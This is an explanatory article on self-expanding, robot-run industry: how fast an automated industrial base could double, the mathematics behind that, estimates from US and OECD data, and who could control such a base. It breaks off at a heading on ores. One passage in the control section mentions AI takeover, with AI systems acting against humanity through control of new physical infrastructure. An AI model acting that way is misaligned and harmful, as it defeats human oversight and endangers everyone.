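# Self-expanding industry: how fast factories that build factories could grow, and who could control them

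## What a self-expanding industrial base is

A self-expanding industrial base is a set of mines, power plants, factories and machines that together can produce more of all of themselves. Most of its output goes into expanding its own productive capacity, a process also called recursive manufacturing. No such base exists yet. Industry today makes nearly everything it uses except the people who run it, and AI-controlled robots are the most obvious candidate to replace them. Several researchers expect physical production to grow very fast once AI and robots have replaced human labour, and call this an industrial explosion. How fast it would go is disputed, as is whether owners, governments or rival states would have time to steer or stop it.

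### What a steelworks needs

About 70% of the world's steel comes from blast furnaces, which use roughly 1,370 kg of iron ore, 780 kg of coal, 270 kg of limestone and 125 kg of scrap per tonne of steel, according to *#steelFacts* (2026), a factbook from the industry's trade association, worldsteel. Most of the rest comes from electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap and reduced iron using about 2.3 gigajoules (640 kilowatt-hours) of electricity per tonne.

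Other industries supply all of this, and they use steel to do it. Mines dig the ore with steel excavators, power plants generate electricity with steel turbines, and engineering firms build furnaces and rolling mills out of steel plate. Industry as a whole therefore already produces its own machines, energy and materials, starting from natural resources such as ore.

The steel industry does not produce its own workers. It employs over six million people by worldsteel's count, which comes to about 300 tonnes per person for the 1,849 million tonnes made in 2025. Machines have greatly reduced the labour needed for each tonne. NPR's *Productivity advances increase profits kill jobs* (2010) gives nearly 15 man-hours per ton in the United States in the 1950s and around two by 2010. More recently, output per worker in U.S. iron and steel mills has fallen. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Output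 per Worker for Manufacturing* (2026) puts the index at 68.9 in 2025, against 100 in 2017. The index counts workers rather than hours, and it can fall when mills run below capacity but keep their staff, so the drop does not necessarily mean that the technology got worse. Mills still cannot make steel without workers.

### Labour as the present limit

Suppose the owners of the steelworks use their profits to build another one. They have to hire its staff away from other employers, because the workforce grows only as fast as the population. If every firm does the same, some of the new plants stand idle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of rapid AI progress, says that in general human labour complements machines, so it eventually limits output however many machines an economy builds. The stock of machines has never grown explosively because of this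 limit.

The same shortage affects how an economy uses its output. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital (buildings and equipment). *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) explains that extra factories are of little use without workers to staff them.

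Automated labour would change this, because robots and computer chips are manufactured goods. An economy that could use them in place of workers could build its workforce along with its factories. Factories built with reinvested output would then have the labour to run, and growth would compound. Binder estimates that physical output would double roughly every year. His estimate assumes AI that can do human work at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to that.

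Even incomplete automation could raise the labor limit on production substantially. If humans still had to handle one task in 20, Binder reasons, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow about 20-fold before it ran out of people. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that former accountants and drivers can do whatever task remains. If that task takes ten years of training, production would run out of qualified workers much sooner.

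It is also unclear who would want all this output. In the comments on Binder's longer series, *The AI industrial explosion*, one reader objected that production today ends in something a person wants, and that nobody buys a car every other day. Another replied that the owners of the machines might race each other in armaments, which have no natural ceiling on cost. Removing the labour limit makes heavy reinvestment possible but not certain, because somebody still has to choose it.

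### The network copies itself

Industrial growth does not require a machine that can build a copy of itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of self-copying machines, describes two models that a NASA team identified while studying a factory for the Moon. In "unit replication", a single machine takes material from its surroundings and makes an identical copy of itself, as a bacterium does. In "unit growth", a population of specialised devices, none of which can copy itself, together makes all the components of all the devices. The book traces the idea of unit growth to a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann that a self-reproducing system can consist of parts "which are not themselves self-reproductive".

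Existing industry already follows the unit-growth pattern. A lathe cannot make another lathe by itself, but a foundry, a lathe, a milling machine and a few other tools can together make most of the parts for another set. The research organisation Forethought expects an automated economy to work similarly, with many kinds of machines in many factories making parts for one another. Humanoid robots might dominate early on, since most equipment suits human hands, but Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) predicts a shift to more specialised forms. Its publisher labels the paper a rough research note.

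In September 2026 the Chinese company UBTECH opened a humanoid robot plant in Liuzhou under the slogan that robots build robots. *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the robots assist with manufacturing, testing and storage. People still work there, and UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work the robots do alone, according to *Роботы делают роботов* (MixNews, 2026, in Russian). Even if no people worked on the shop floor, the plant would be only one part of the industrial network. Copying the whole network would take more robot plants, chip plants, motor factories, mines and power stations.

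Four terms describe how far a given network has got:

- Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and information that a base can produce itself. A steelworks that fully reuses its process gases can cover 60 to 100% of its power needs, by worldsteel's figures, so its closure in electricity is high, although the coal behind those gases comes from outside.
- Imported parts are components that a base cannot make and must receive from elsewhere; engineers also call them vitamins. A lunar factory might cast its own metal frames and still get its computer chips from Earth.
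- A seed factory is the smallest starting set of equipment from which a self-expanding base can grow. In a scheme of Freitas's that Freitas and Merkle recount, a simple seed builds a complex factory, and the factory then builds a space probe.
- Doubling time is the time a base needs to double its productive capacity, and equals 0.69 divided by the yearly growth rate *g*. World steel output rose from 850 million tonnes in 2000 to 1,849 million in 2025, about 3.1% a year, which gives a doubling time of roughly 22 years.

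An industrial base with high closure can depend on outside suppliers. If it makes 99% of its own parts, it still needs the last 1%, and it needs twice as many of them each time it doubles. Unless its suppliers double their output on the same schedule, its growth slows to their pace. Complete or nearly complete closure seems to be rare even for machine-making alone. Freitas and Merkle single out Muncy, a town in a somewhat remote part of central Pennsylvania, as remarkable because its machine industry is nearly self-sufficient.

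### Turning resources into capacity

Expansion means enlarging the resources and productive capacity that an actor uses. In a self-expanding base, the two grow together. Ore is made into steel for drills, trucks and rails, which open deposits that were previously too deep or too far away. Similarly, solar panels on empty land can power the plants that refine silicon for more panels. Freitas observes that a growing lunar factory could build both production machinery and the machines that make new machines, so its capacity would rise at an increasing rate.

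In an ordinary mining boom, people spend most of the proceeds on consumption, and the number of available miners and builders limits how many more mines can open. With automated labour, the output of each deposit or energy source could instead go into building the equipment to reach the next one, and the industrial base could keep growing until it needed a resource it could neither reach nor replace.

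Expansion also makes resources harder to get. A growing base uses the best deposits early and then moves on to lower ore grades, deeper wells and longer hauls, as *The AI industrial explosion* acknowledges, so each tonne takes more machinery than the last. Whether this stops growth depends on extraction's share of the economy. Binder puts mining at only about 1% of output, which leaves room for large cost increases. He makes an exception for oil, whose cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown severalfold. He expects other energy sources to replace it, though growth would slow somewhat.

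### Better technology and self-improving software

An industrial base can expand without new inventions. Binder's calculation assumes fixed production methods and no research. Economists usually hold that a country already using the best available methods needs new ideas to grow, but the theory behind that view assumes that workers cannot be manufactured.

According to Forethought, an industrial base that copies itself with constant robot technology grows at a constant rate, resource limits aside. If robots become twice as easy to make, the growth rate doubles, so a base that doubled every two years would then double every year. Growth therefore speeds up as technology improves.

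Recursive self-improvement in AI is a separate process. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a paper on the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, uses the term for AI that helps with its own research and development, producing better AI that can help further. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that some definitions would cover almost any technology that contributes to its own improvement, and proposes a stricter test, under which AI systems must be able to accelerate AI progress even if outside inputs such as human labour and computing hardware do not grow. A looser definition could include the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which presumably helped Xerox's engineers design the next copier, although *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that this feedback loop fizzled out almost at once.

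Industrial expansion reverses the conditions of that test because it adds physical inputs. It is also slower to start. A company that has trained a powerful AI system can immediately run millions of copies in parallel, whereas Forethought expects that building millions of robots would take years even with a perfected design. The processes can still reinforce each other, since AI systems could design better robots and factories, and those factories could supply the power plants and chips that AI systems need.

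### Three relations of control

Control is the ability of owners, citizens, states or rivals to direct, limit or stop an industrial base. Much of it currently depends on labour, because people who can refuse to work, pay taxes or fight have some say over what happens. Full automation would affect control in three relationships.

Owners control their machines today through managers and workers who carry out instructions and notice when something goes wrong. Freitas and Merkle expect early self-copying factories to take their control signals from outside, and think mature ones might run with full autonomy. The owners of an autonomous factory would still have legal title to it, but they would need a technical means of stopping the machines. Forethought also raises the possibility of AI takeover, in which AI systems act against humanity as a whole. Many routes to takeover involve AI control of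 new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth would bring the danger sooner.

Citizens have power over states because governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Binder argues that this need has supported political accountability, and that rulers who live on oil revenue can already ignore their people and often do. An automated industrial base could put every government in that position. Norway is a democracy with a great deal of oil, which suggests that accountability does not depend only on a government's material need for its citizens, although Norway's institutions were in place before the oil money arrived.

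Rivals can restrain each other as long as neither pulls far ahead. At the steel industry's recent doubling time of 22 years, a two-year lead means about 6% more output. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, the same lead means four times the output. Fast growth would also make any agreement to hold back less effective. If two states took three years to negotiate a limit while their industries doubled annually, those industries would be eight times as large by the end of the talks as at the start.

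### From von Neumann to the industrial explosion

Von Neumann gave the idea its first detailed form in lectures in 1948 and 1949. He imagined a machine in a stockroom of spare parts, with instructions on a memory tape. It would fetch parts, assemble a copy of itself and then copy the tape into the new machine. He found this design hard to analyse mathematically and moved on to self-reproducing automata on a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules. Engineers and physicists took up the physical version. Edward Moore proposed artificial plants that would multiply along the seashore in 1956, Freeman Dyson sketched self-copying systems for deserts and for space in 1970, and NASA's lunar study followed in 1980. Freitas and Merkle quote an engineer who proposed a tool factory able to reproduce its own essential parts and recalled meeting "complete opposition". Economists developed a separate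 line of work. Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s to record what each industry buys from every other, and von Neumann worked out how fast an economy could grow if it produced all its own inputs. Robin Hanson in 2001, and Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek in 2023, considered growth under full automation. In 2025 Forethought's note and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* used the name industrial explosion for the physical counterpart of rapid AI progress, and in 2026 Binder applied von Neumann's growth calculation to the United States' input-output tables.

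## The mathematics of growth when industry makes its own inputs

The simplest self-expanding industrial base makes one product, a general-purpose machine that builds more machines. Suppose each installed machine turns out *a* new ones a year. The owners install a share *s* of them (the savings rate) and sell the rest for consumption, while a fraction *d* of the installed stock wears out every year. A stock of *K* machines then changes as follows:

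yearly increase in *K* = (*s* · *a* − *d*) · *K*

Every new machine helps to build the next ones, so the stock grows by a fixed proportion each year. Its growth is therefore exponential, *K*(*t*) = *K*(0) · exp(*gt*), with *g* = *s* · *a* − *d*. If a workforce of fixed size built the machines by hand, the stock would grow linearly, by a fixed number of machines each year.

Growth depends heavily on the savings rate. With *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, owners who reinvest everything get *g* = 0.7 and a doubling time of one year. Owners who reinvest a fifth, roughly the share in today's economies by Binder's estimate, get *g* = 0.06 and a doubling time of almost 12 years. *The AI industrial explosion* gives an example of two countries of equal size that could each grow at 0.8 a year. One reinvests everything and the other only half, and after two years the first produces about twice as much as the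 second. At these rates, a government that let its citizens consume more would see its economy fall behind others in size within a single electoral term.

### Von Neumann's model

A real industrial base makes thousands of products, and each industry depends on the others. The standard treatment is von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), first presented at a Princeton seminar in 1932. He imagined an economy in which goods are made chiefly from one another, often circularly, and the same good can be made by several processes. He wanted to know which processes the economy would use, how fast it would grow, and what prices and interest rate would result.

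He made three strong assumptions: that doubling all the inputs of a process doubles its output, that natural resources and labour are available without limit, and that people reinvest all income beyond the necessities of life. Automation would make the assumption about labour nearly true, though natural resources would still be limited. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would dramatically raise the growth rate.

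Von Neumann handled wear by treating a used machine as a different good from a new one. A process might take in steel and a new lathe, and give out parts and a one-year-old lathe. Economists working from input-output tables usually write a simpler version:

*x* = *Ax* + (*g* + *d*)*Bx*

Here *x* lists every industry's yearly output. *A* records the inputs each industry uses up per unit of output, such as the ore that goes into steel. *B* records the capital each industry must have installed per unit of yearly output. *Bx* is therefore the economy's whole capital stock, *dBx* replaces the part that wears out, and *gBx* is the new capital that lets every industry expand at the rate *g*. The equation leaves nothing for consumption, so *g* is the maximum growth rate.

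Two industries are enough to see how it works. One makes material and the other makes machines, with these requirements:

| Needed per unit of yearly output | Material industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Material used up | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Machines installed | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Material output is *m* and machine output is *k*. The two industries use all the material, so *m* = 0.1*m* + 0.4*k*, which gives *m* = (4/9)*k*. All the new machines go into replacement and expansion, so *k* = (*g* + *d*)(1.5*m* + 0.8*k*). Substituting for *m* gives *k* = (*g* + *d*) · 1.467*k*, so *g* + *d* = 0.68.

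Suppose an industrial base makes 4 units of material and 9 machines a year. The material industry uses 0.4 units of the material, and the machine industry uses the other 3.6. The material industry needs 6 installed machines and the machine industry needs 7.2, for a total of 13.2. If no machines wear out, the base adds 9 machines a year to this stock, so it grows at 0.68 a year and doubles in about 1.0 years. If a tenth of the stock wears out each year, 1.32 of the 9 new machines are replacements, so growth drops to 0.58 a year and doubling takes 1.2 years.

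### The fastest-growing mix

No other mix of the two outputs can sustain this growth rate. Suppose the owners build as much capacity for material as for machines, 9 units of each. The base now needs 20.7 installed machines to produce the same 9 new machines, so it grows at only 0.43 a year, and 4.5 units of material go to waste annually. If the owners instead build too little material capacity, machine plants sit idle for lack of material.

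The Perron-Frobenius theorem extends this to any number of industries. To apply it, rearrange the equation (leaving out depreciation) as

(*I* − *A*)⁻¹*Bx* = (1/*g*)*x*

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers unchanged. The matrix on the left gives the total output that each industry must supply, directly and through its customers, to build the capital behind one more unit of yearly output. In the example its entries are 0.67 and 0.36 in the first row and 1.5 and 0.8 in the second. A solution *x* is an eigenvector, a list of outputs that the matrix scales up or down without changing their proportions. By the theorem, a matrix whose entries are all positive has exactly one eigenvector (apart from its overall size) with every entry positive. Any other eigenvector would require some industry to produce a negative quantity. The positive one belongs to the largest eigenvalue,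 here 1.467, and the growth rate is one divided by that number.

The mix is not always unique in von Neumann's more general model. He proved that the growth rate has a single value, but two processes might make the same good equally well, and the economy could then use either. He also had to assume that every good enters every process, if only in a tiny amount, because otherwise the economy could split into unconnected parts. An industry that nothing else in the base depends on, such as hairdressing once there are no workers to serve, drops out of the fastest mix.

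Each diagonal entry of the matrix is an industry's payback time, which is how long its capital takes to produce as much of the industry's own output as was used, directly and indirectly, to build that capital. *The AI industrial explosion* proves that the whole economy cannot grow faster than one divided by the payback time of any single industry. In the example, the payback times are 0.67 years for material and 0.8 years for machines, so either limit alone would allow growth of at least 1.25 a year. The true rate is about half that, because each industry also has to build capacity in the other. An engineer can therefore calculate an upper limit on growth by studying only solar panels or only steel, but the economy may grow much more slowly.

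In von Neumann's model, the highest possible growth rate equals the lowest interest rate at which no process earns a profit above its financing cost. At 68% a year, a dollar due in ten years would be worth about a tenth of a cent today. Bridges, forests and other investments with slow returns would struggle to compete for funds with machines that build machines. The high return on these machines gives private owners a strong reason to reinvest even if nobody orders them to. Once people consume part of the output, growth falls below the rate of return, as in the one-product case.

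### Construction lags

So far a new machine has started work the moment it exists. In practice steel and concrete sit in half-built plants for months. If capacity starts producing only after a construction lag of *L* years, the machines that come into service today are the output of the stock that existed *L* years ago:

yearly increase in *K*(*t*) = *a* · *K*(*t* − *L*)

Assume the stock still grows exponentially, at some unknown rate *g*. Then the stock *L* years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of exp(−*gL*), and substituting this gives

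*g* = *a* · exp(−*gL*)

The growth rate appears on both sides, because a faster-growing base was further behind its present size when it committed the materials. The equation has no solution in ordinary algebra but is easy to solve by trial. For *a* = 0.8, with no wear:

| Lag *L* | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.87 years |
| 3 months | 0.68 | 1.03 years |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.17 years |
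| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.41 years |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 1.84 years |

The lag in this formula is shorter than the construction time because builders commit materials gradually, until just before completion. Binder takes the effective lag as about half the construction time, so a plant that takes six months to build belongs in the three-month row.

A long lag also reduces the benefit of better machinery. Doubling *a* to 1.6 doubles growth when there is no lag, but with a one-year lag it raises growth only from 0.49 to 0.75. Building machines faster then becomes worth more than making each machine produce faster. A government that made every finished plant wait a year for inspection would cut growth from 0.80 to 0.49, even if it refused no permits. Growth would still be exponential, because the equation has a positive solution however long the lag, as long as a machine produces more than it loses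 to wear.

With many industries, each input can have its own lead time. *The AI industrial explosion* therefore marks up each coefficient according to how early the industrial base must commit that input. The markup depends on the growth rate *g*, so Binder guesses a value for *g*, adjusts the coefficients, solves for a new *g* and repeats until the two agree. Medvegyev (1984) addressed a similar problem earlier in *A General Existence Theorem for von Neumann Economic Growth Models*, which extended von Neumann's theory to coefficients that vary continuously with the growth rate and prices.

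### A fixed supply of imported parts

A fixed supply of imported parts ends exponential growth, while lags only slow it. If a base makes 96% of the mass of new plant itself and imports the other 4%, each tonne of new plant needs 40 kg of imported parts. With 10 tonnes of parts arriving a year, the base can add at most 10 / 0.04 = 250 tonnes of plant a year, however many machines it has.

At first the limit has no effect. A base of 100 tonnes that doubles yearly adds only about 70 tonnes a year at the start, well within its supply of imported parts. After a little under two years it reaches 360 tonnes and uses all the imported parts available. From then on it grows by a constant amount each year. After ten years it weighs about 2,400 tonnes, whereas unrestricted doubling would have taken it past 100,000.

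Wear eventually stops linear growth. If a tenth of the plant wears out each year and nobody can salvage the imported parts, the plant stops growing at 2,500 tonnes, because replacing its losses then takes all 250 tonnes of yearly construction.

Higher closure helps only briefly. Cutting the imported share from 4% to 1% raises the limit fourfold, to 1,000 tonnes a year, but a base that doubles annually uses up that gain in two years. To keep growing exponentially without larger deliveries, the base has to keep halving its imported share.

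This is a difficulty for *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System* (Shubov, 2021), which describes a factory on the Moon or another body that makes simple machines itself and gets its most complicated ones from Earth. Shubov expects exponential growth to begin while some high technology still comes from Earth, but that growth can last only while deliveries keep pace. Away from the Moon, the factory also needs people from Earth, since astronauts operate it and Shubov expects the crew to grow along with it. If the crew grew in strict proportion to the factory, ten people would become about 10¹⁶ after the 50 doublings he has in mind. He expects the finished civilisation to have the same population, so all of its people would be working at the factory.

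A supplier of such parts has considerable control over the base, because it can stop exponential growth without an embargo, just by holding deliveries constant. How long this control lasts depends on how quickly the base can learn to make the parts itself.

### How many doublings a resource allows

Exponential growth also stops when it reaches the limit of a resource it needs. The number of doublings before that point is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the available resource to present use.

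Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW) of power. The Earth intercepts sunlight over a disc 6,371 km in radius, at about 1,360 watts per square metre, and reflects about 30% of it. It absorbs the rest, roughly 120,000 TW, or 6,000 times human use. Human energy use would match that after about 13 doublings. It would take about 44 doublings to match the Sun's whole output of 3.86 × 10²⁶ watts, which is about 19 trillion times human use.

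These counts of doublings depend little on the exact figures. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* that solar power on Earth could raise energy capture about 3,000-fold, or roughly 12 doublings, and that solar power in space could raise it a further billionfold, or about 30 more. Their combined increase is about a sixth of the ratio above, which reduces the count by fewer than three doublings. Shubov's count is about 50 because he starts from a single factory. Fifty doublings to his final 10¹⁹ tonnes of structures and machinery imply a starting mass of around 9,000 tonnes.

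The doubling time makes far more difference. World steel output has recently grown at a pace that doubles it every 22 years. At that pace, 13 doublings would take nearly three centuries and 44 would take almost a thousand years. At one year per doubling, they would take 13 and 44 years.

Most of the expansion also comes at the end. A base that uses 1% of the sunlight reaching the ground is fewer than seven doublings from using all of it, though a legislature might reasonably feel that such a small share leaves it time. If each doubling takes a year, and a law takes five years to pass and enforce, the base would already be using about a third of the sunlight when the law took effect.

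### When travel sets the pace

The count of 44 doublings assumes that the base can reach each new resource as soon as it has the machines to use it. Over large distances it cannot, and growth becomes frontier-limited, meaning that it depends on how fast the base can travel to new resources rather than how fast it can copy itself.

Suppose a base spreads outward from one site over a surface with evenly distributed resources. To grow at an annual rate *g*, its area π*r*² must grow at that rate, so its edge must advance at a speed of *gr*/2. In three dimensions the required speed is *gr*/3. Either way, the edge must move faster as the base gets larger, until it reaches the top speed *v* of whatever carries the machines. It reaches that speed at *r* = 2*v*/*g* on a surface and *r* = 3*v*/*g* in space.

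Beyond that radius, the edge advances at a constant speed. The base's area grows with the square of time if it spreads across a surface, or its volume grows with the cube if it spreads in three dimensions, so each doubling takes longer than the last. Doubling the volume requires a 26% larger radius, so a base that has been spreading at full speed for 100 years needs another 26 years to double its volume. A base on a surface would need another 41 years to double its area.

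On Earth this limit is unlikely to matter, because ships reach any coast within weeks and an industrial base would fill the available land long before travel held it back. A base spreading from a single lunar site might reach the limit early. If crews could extend roads and power lines by 100 km a year, a base that doubled yearly would become limited by the speed of its frontier at a radius of about 290 km. In the solar system, with spacecraft travelling at 30 km per second, the same change would come at about 27 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun, not far short of Neptune's orbit. This is only a rough guide, because the solar system's material is not evenly spread, but proposals to build solar collectors from Mercury's material fall well within that distance.

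Travel speed limits growth between the stars from the start. Even expanding at the speed of light, a base that doubles every year would become frontier-limited at 4.3 light-years, about the distance to the nearest star. Beyond that distance, a base that could copy itself in a month would spread no faster than one that took a year.

A head start also matters less when growth is limited by how fast the frontier can advance. With output doubling every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. But if two rivals have expanded through space at the same speed, one for 102 years and the other for 100, and neither blocks the other, the leader has only about 6% more volume.

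### What the equations leave open

Growth is exponential while a base makes all its own inputs from resources within reach, linear when a fixed flow of imports limits it, and proportional to a power of time when travel limits it. Theory gives these forms, but the speed depends entirely on the numbers in *A* and *B*, which theory cannot supply. If both industries in the example needed 20 times as many installed machines, the base would take 20 years to double without wear, close to the recent pace of world steel. With the 10% wear rate it would shrink, a case von Neumann allowed for when he noted that the available processes "may really be unproductive".

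The coefficients can also change as the base grows. Poorer ore raises the entries in *B* and lowers *g*, while better technology lowers them and raises *g*. Zalai (2003) points out in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium* that von Neumann held the coefficients fixed and did not offer his model as a full description of a real economy. Zalai also reports that the economist Tjalling Koopmans praised the methods and enormous influence of von Neumann's paper but called it "a paper that is not very good economics".

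Even accurate coefficients would give only the fastest growth that a set of production methods permits. They can't be used to predict whether owners will reinvest, or whether governments will let them. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, complained that Binder's calculations show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. The complaint is fair, but an upper limit on growth is still informative. If measured coefficients implied a doubling time of 20 years even with free labour and full reinvestment, fast growth would require new technology. Binder's doubling time of about one year is based on coefficients for 398 American industries.

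## Estimates from national production data

Davidson and Hadshar's research note from Forethought contains two rough estimates of how quickly an automated industrial base could double at the start. Both estimates are about one year, assuming today's physical technology with cheap, abundant AI directing the machines.

### Two quick estimates

One estimate is the time that American manufacturing, treated as a single large factory, would take to produce goods worth as much as its own buildings and machines. This is about 2.1 years, based on 2022 figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts. The note gives these figures as $2.6 billion of value produced and $5.4 billion of physical capital. They must be trillions, because *The AI industrial explosion* draws on the same agency's accounts and counts about $27 trillion of private buildings and equipment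 in the whole country, five thousand times the printed figure for manufacturing. The error does not affect the estimate, which depends only on the ratio of capital to value produced.

Davidson and Hadshar read this as a doubling time of two years, but it is a payback time. If each new machine starts producing as soon as it is built, capital grows at 2.6/5.4 = 0.48 a year and doubles in about 1.4 years, before accounting for wear.

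This figure ignores labour, which makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital, but automated plants could run day and night, which they think more than makes up for this. They consider it a small problem that complex factories often take over a year to build. Finally, they suppose that very capable AI would run the equipment better than people do and cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four. This guess lowers the estimate from the two years derived from the national accounts to one year or less.

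The other estimate starts from a humanoid robot that does physical work as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar suppose that the robot works three times the hours and is twice as productive as the average worker, which makes its work worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000 to make, it repays that in five months.

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short a doubling time, because the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. The manufacturer might spread that cost over ten years. An economy that doubled its robots every year would have to double its robot factories too, and each factory would have to recover its cost within a year. Builders would also have to put up factories in weeks, at great extra expense. Both problems are much smaller at a doubling time of around two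 years, so Davidson and Hadshar estimate one to two years. They then calculate that if AI took over the mental work in robot production, and that work is half the cost, the doubling time would halve to about a year or less.

They rightly give this second method less weight. Binder does the same calculation with a $30,000 robot and labour at $30 an hour, and gets a payback time of six weeks. Neither figure is a good guide to growth, because today's wages reflect a shortage of workers, which robots would end. Once robots were plentiful, another robot would be worth little without another factory to work in.

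The BEA figures imply that American manufacturing as a whole takes more than a year to double its capital. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, starts from the claim that factories today usually double their capital in a few weeks to a few months, which might be true of a plant that buys all its materials and parts.

### A calculation from 398 industries

The $5.4 trillion figure leaves out the equipment of the mines, power stations, railways and builders that factories depend on. Binder's calculation includes them. It is not a fully independent check on the Forethought note, because Davidson and Hadshar thank him and his collaborator Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the factory comparison.

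Binder applies the growth equation of the previous section to the US input-output tables for 2017, still the most recent detailed set. *The AI industrial explosion* uses the 398 of their 402 industries that appear both as an industry and as a product. The tables supply *A*, the materials and services that each industry uses up. For *B*, the capital that each industry needs, Binder uses BEA's accounts of fixed assets, which list about 60 types of equipment and structures. He matches each type to the industry that makes it, so a warehouse counts as output of the construction industry and a car as output of the vehicle industry. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20% of its value a year and structures 2 to 4%. Private industry also relies on public roads, water systems and power companies, so he adds about $7 trillion for these, bringing total capital to $34 trillion.

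The capital data are coarser than the rest. They are divided into only about 70 industries, so each of the 398 industries takes the average of its parent group. Chip plants therefore get the same capital per dollar of output as electronics manufacturing in general, although they are among the most expensive factories in the world.

Binder then replaces the workers by adding two industries, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every other industry buys computing to replace all its staff, and also buys robot bodies to replace those who did physical work. Each body costs $30,000 and, working almost without a break, does the work of about four full-time employees. No large robot industry exists to supply data, so he bases its inputs on those of machinery, electronics, vehicle and electrical equipment makers, and assumes it uses the buildings and machines of a car factory.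 For computing, he uses Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match a human brain. At that rate, one eight-chip server replaces 130 workers and costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

The robot price is a forecast. Binder says humanoids now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and makers build them in small numbers with a lot of custom engineering. He expects the price to fall once they are produced in volumes similar to cars, since the parts are similar. He also notes that the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized model for around $13,500.

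### How hard the plants run

Most factories are idle for much of the week, so the same machines could produce far more. Binder calculates growth at four levels of plant use, based mainly on a Census Bureau survey that asks manufacturers how much they could produce:

- *Current* use is what plants actually do.
- At *full production*, they run at capacity during their existing shifts.
- At *emergency* use, they run day and night as in a war, with stops for maintenance and tool changes.
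- *Round-the-clock* use means all 168 hours of every week with no stops at all.

The table gives his yearly growth rates as revised on 9 May 2026. In that revision he modelled the robot and computing industries more realistically, which lowered the rates somewhat. Each column of growth rates adds one more cost to those on its left.

| Plant use | Free labour | Robots and computing | Costlier mining and fuel | Construction lags | Final doubling time |
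|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.3 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| Round the clock | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 9 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the bottom two rows. Robots could change tools and make repairs faster than people, but equipment would still have to cool down and cutting tools would wear out. The bottom row also depends on longer hours in industries such as construction, which now runs about 40 hours a week. Using its cranes and excavators for all 168 hours would get roughly four times as much work out of them. Binder assumes that machines wear out with age, regardless of how heavily they are used. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth would be about 0.09 lower in the bottom row and 0.025 lower at emergency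 use.

The cost of replacing workers matters more than Binder suggests in his later article, where he writes that a tenfold increase would not affect growth significantly. In the revised tables, a tenfold increase lowers growth at emergency use from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthens the doubling time from about ten months to a year and a half. Computing could also be more than ten times as expensive, because Carlsmith's range for the computing needed to match the brain spans four orders of magnitude. In a comment posted as djbinder, Binder accepts that AI needing 1,000 times as much computing could slow growth substantially, but he doubts the slowdown would last long, since the cost of running AI keeps falling.

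Construction lags are less of an obstacle. The table assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures, which corresponds to a building that takes a year to put up. Most factories now take one to two years, though Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days. Even if the average wait for every structure were two years, growth would be 0.49 a year, provided equipment arrived immediately and mining costs stayed the same. A government that slowed all construction that much would lengthen the doubling time from about ten months to 17, but growth would still be far above today's rates.

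These rates also require a very different mix of industries. In the fastest-growing economy, construction's share of output rises from 4.7% to 19.5% and machinery's from 1.1% to 17.1%, while robots account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. The US currently makes too many consumer goods and services to grow this fast. Changing over would take several years, and *The AI industrial explosion* covers that period separately. Owners would also have to reinvest everything. If people instead consume as much as is optimal in a standard economic model of saving, Binder finds doubling times of 2.2 years at emergency use and 1.2 years round the clock.

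### Other countries

To check whether American statistics happen to favour fast growth, Binder repeated the free-labour calculation at current plant use for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, using tables with 45 industries. He excluded Ireland, where multinational companies book profits they earn elsewhere, and the United Kingdom, whose capital data look faulty. The other 16 have an average growth rate of 0.54 a year, which gives a doubling time of 1.3 years. Doubling times range from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 years in Germany.

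The ranking is weak evidence of real differences between countries, because statistical offices make different assumptions about how long buildings and machines last. A longer assumed life makes the capital stock look larger and growth slower. Germany ranks last, which would be surprising for one of the world's leading makers of machine tools. The narrow range of the estimates is more informative, because it means that the US result is not due to a quirk of American accounts. However, the countries' results are not fully independent, since they all buy similar machines from many of the same suppliers. China, which has the largest manufacturing sector, is not in the sample because Binder could not find reliable data.

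The coarser tables also give a slightly lower growth rate for the United States, 0.54 a year compared with 0.61 from the data on 398 industries. Averaging industries together seems to have lowered the US estimate, so more detailed data might also give somewhat higher rates for the other countries.

### Ores

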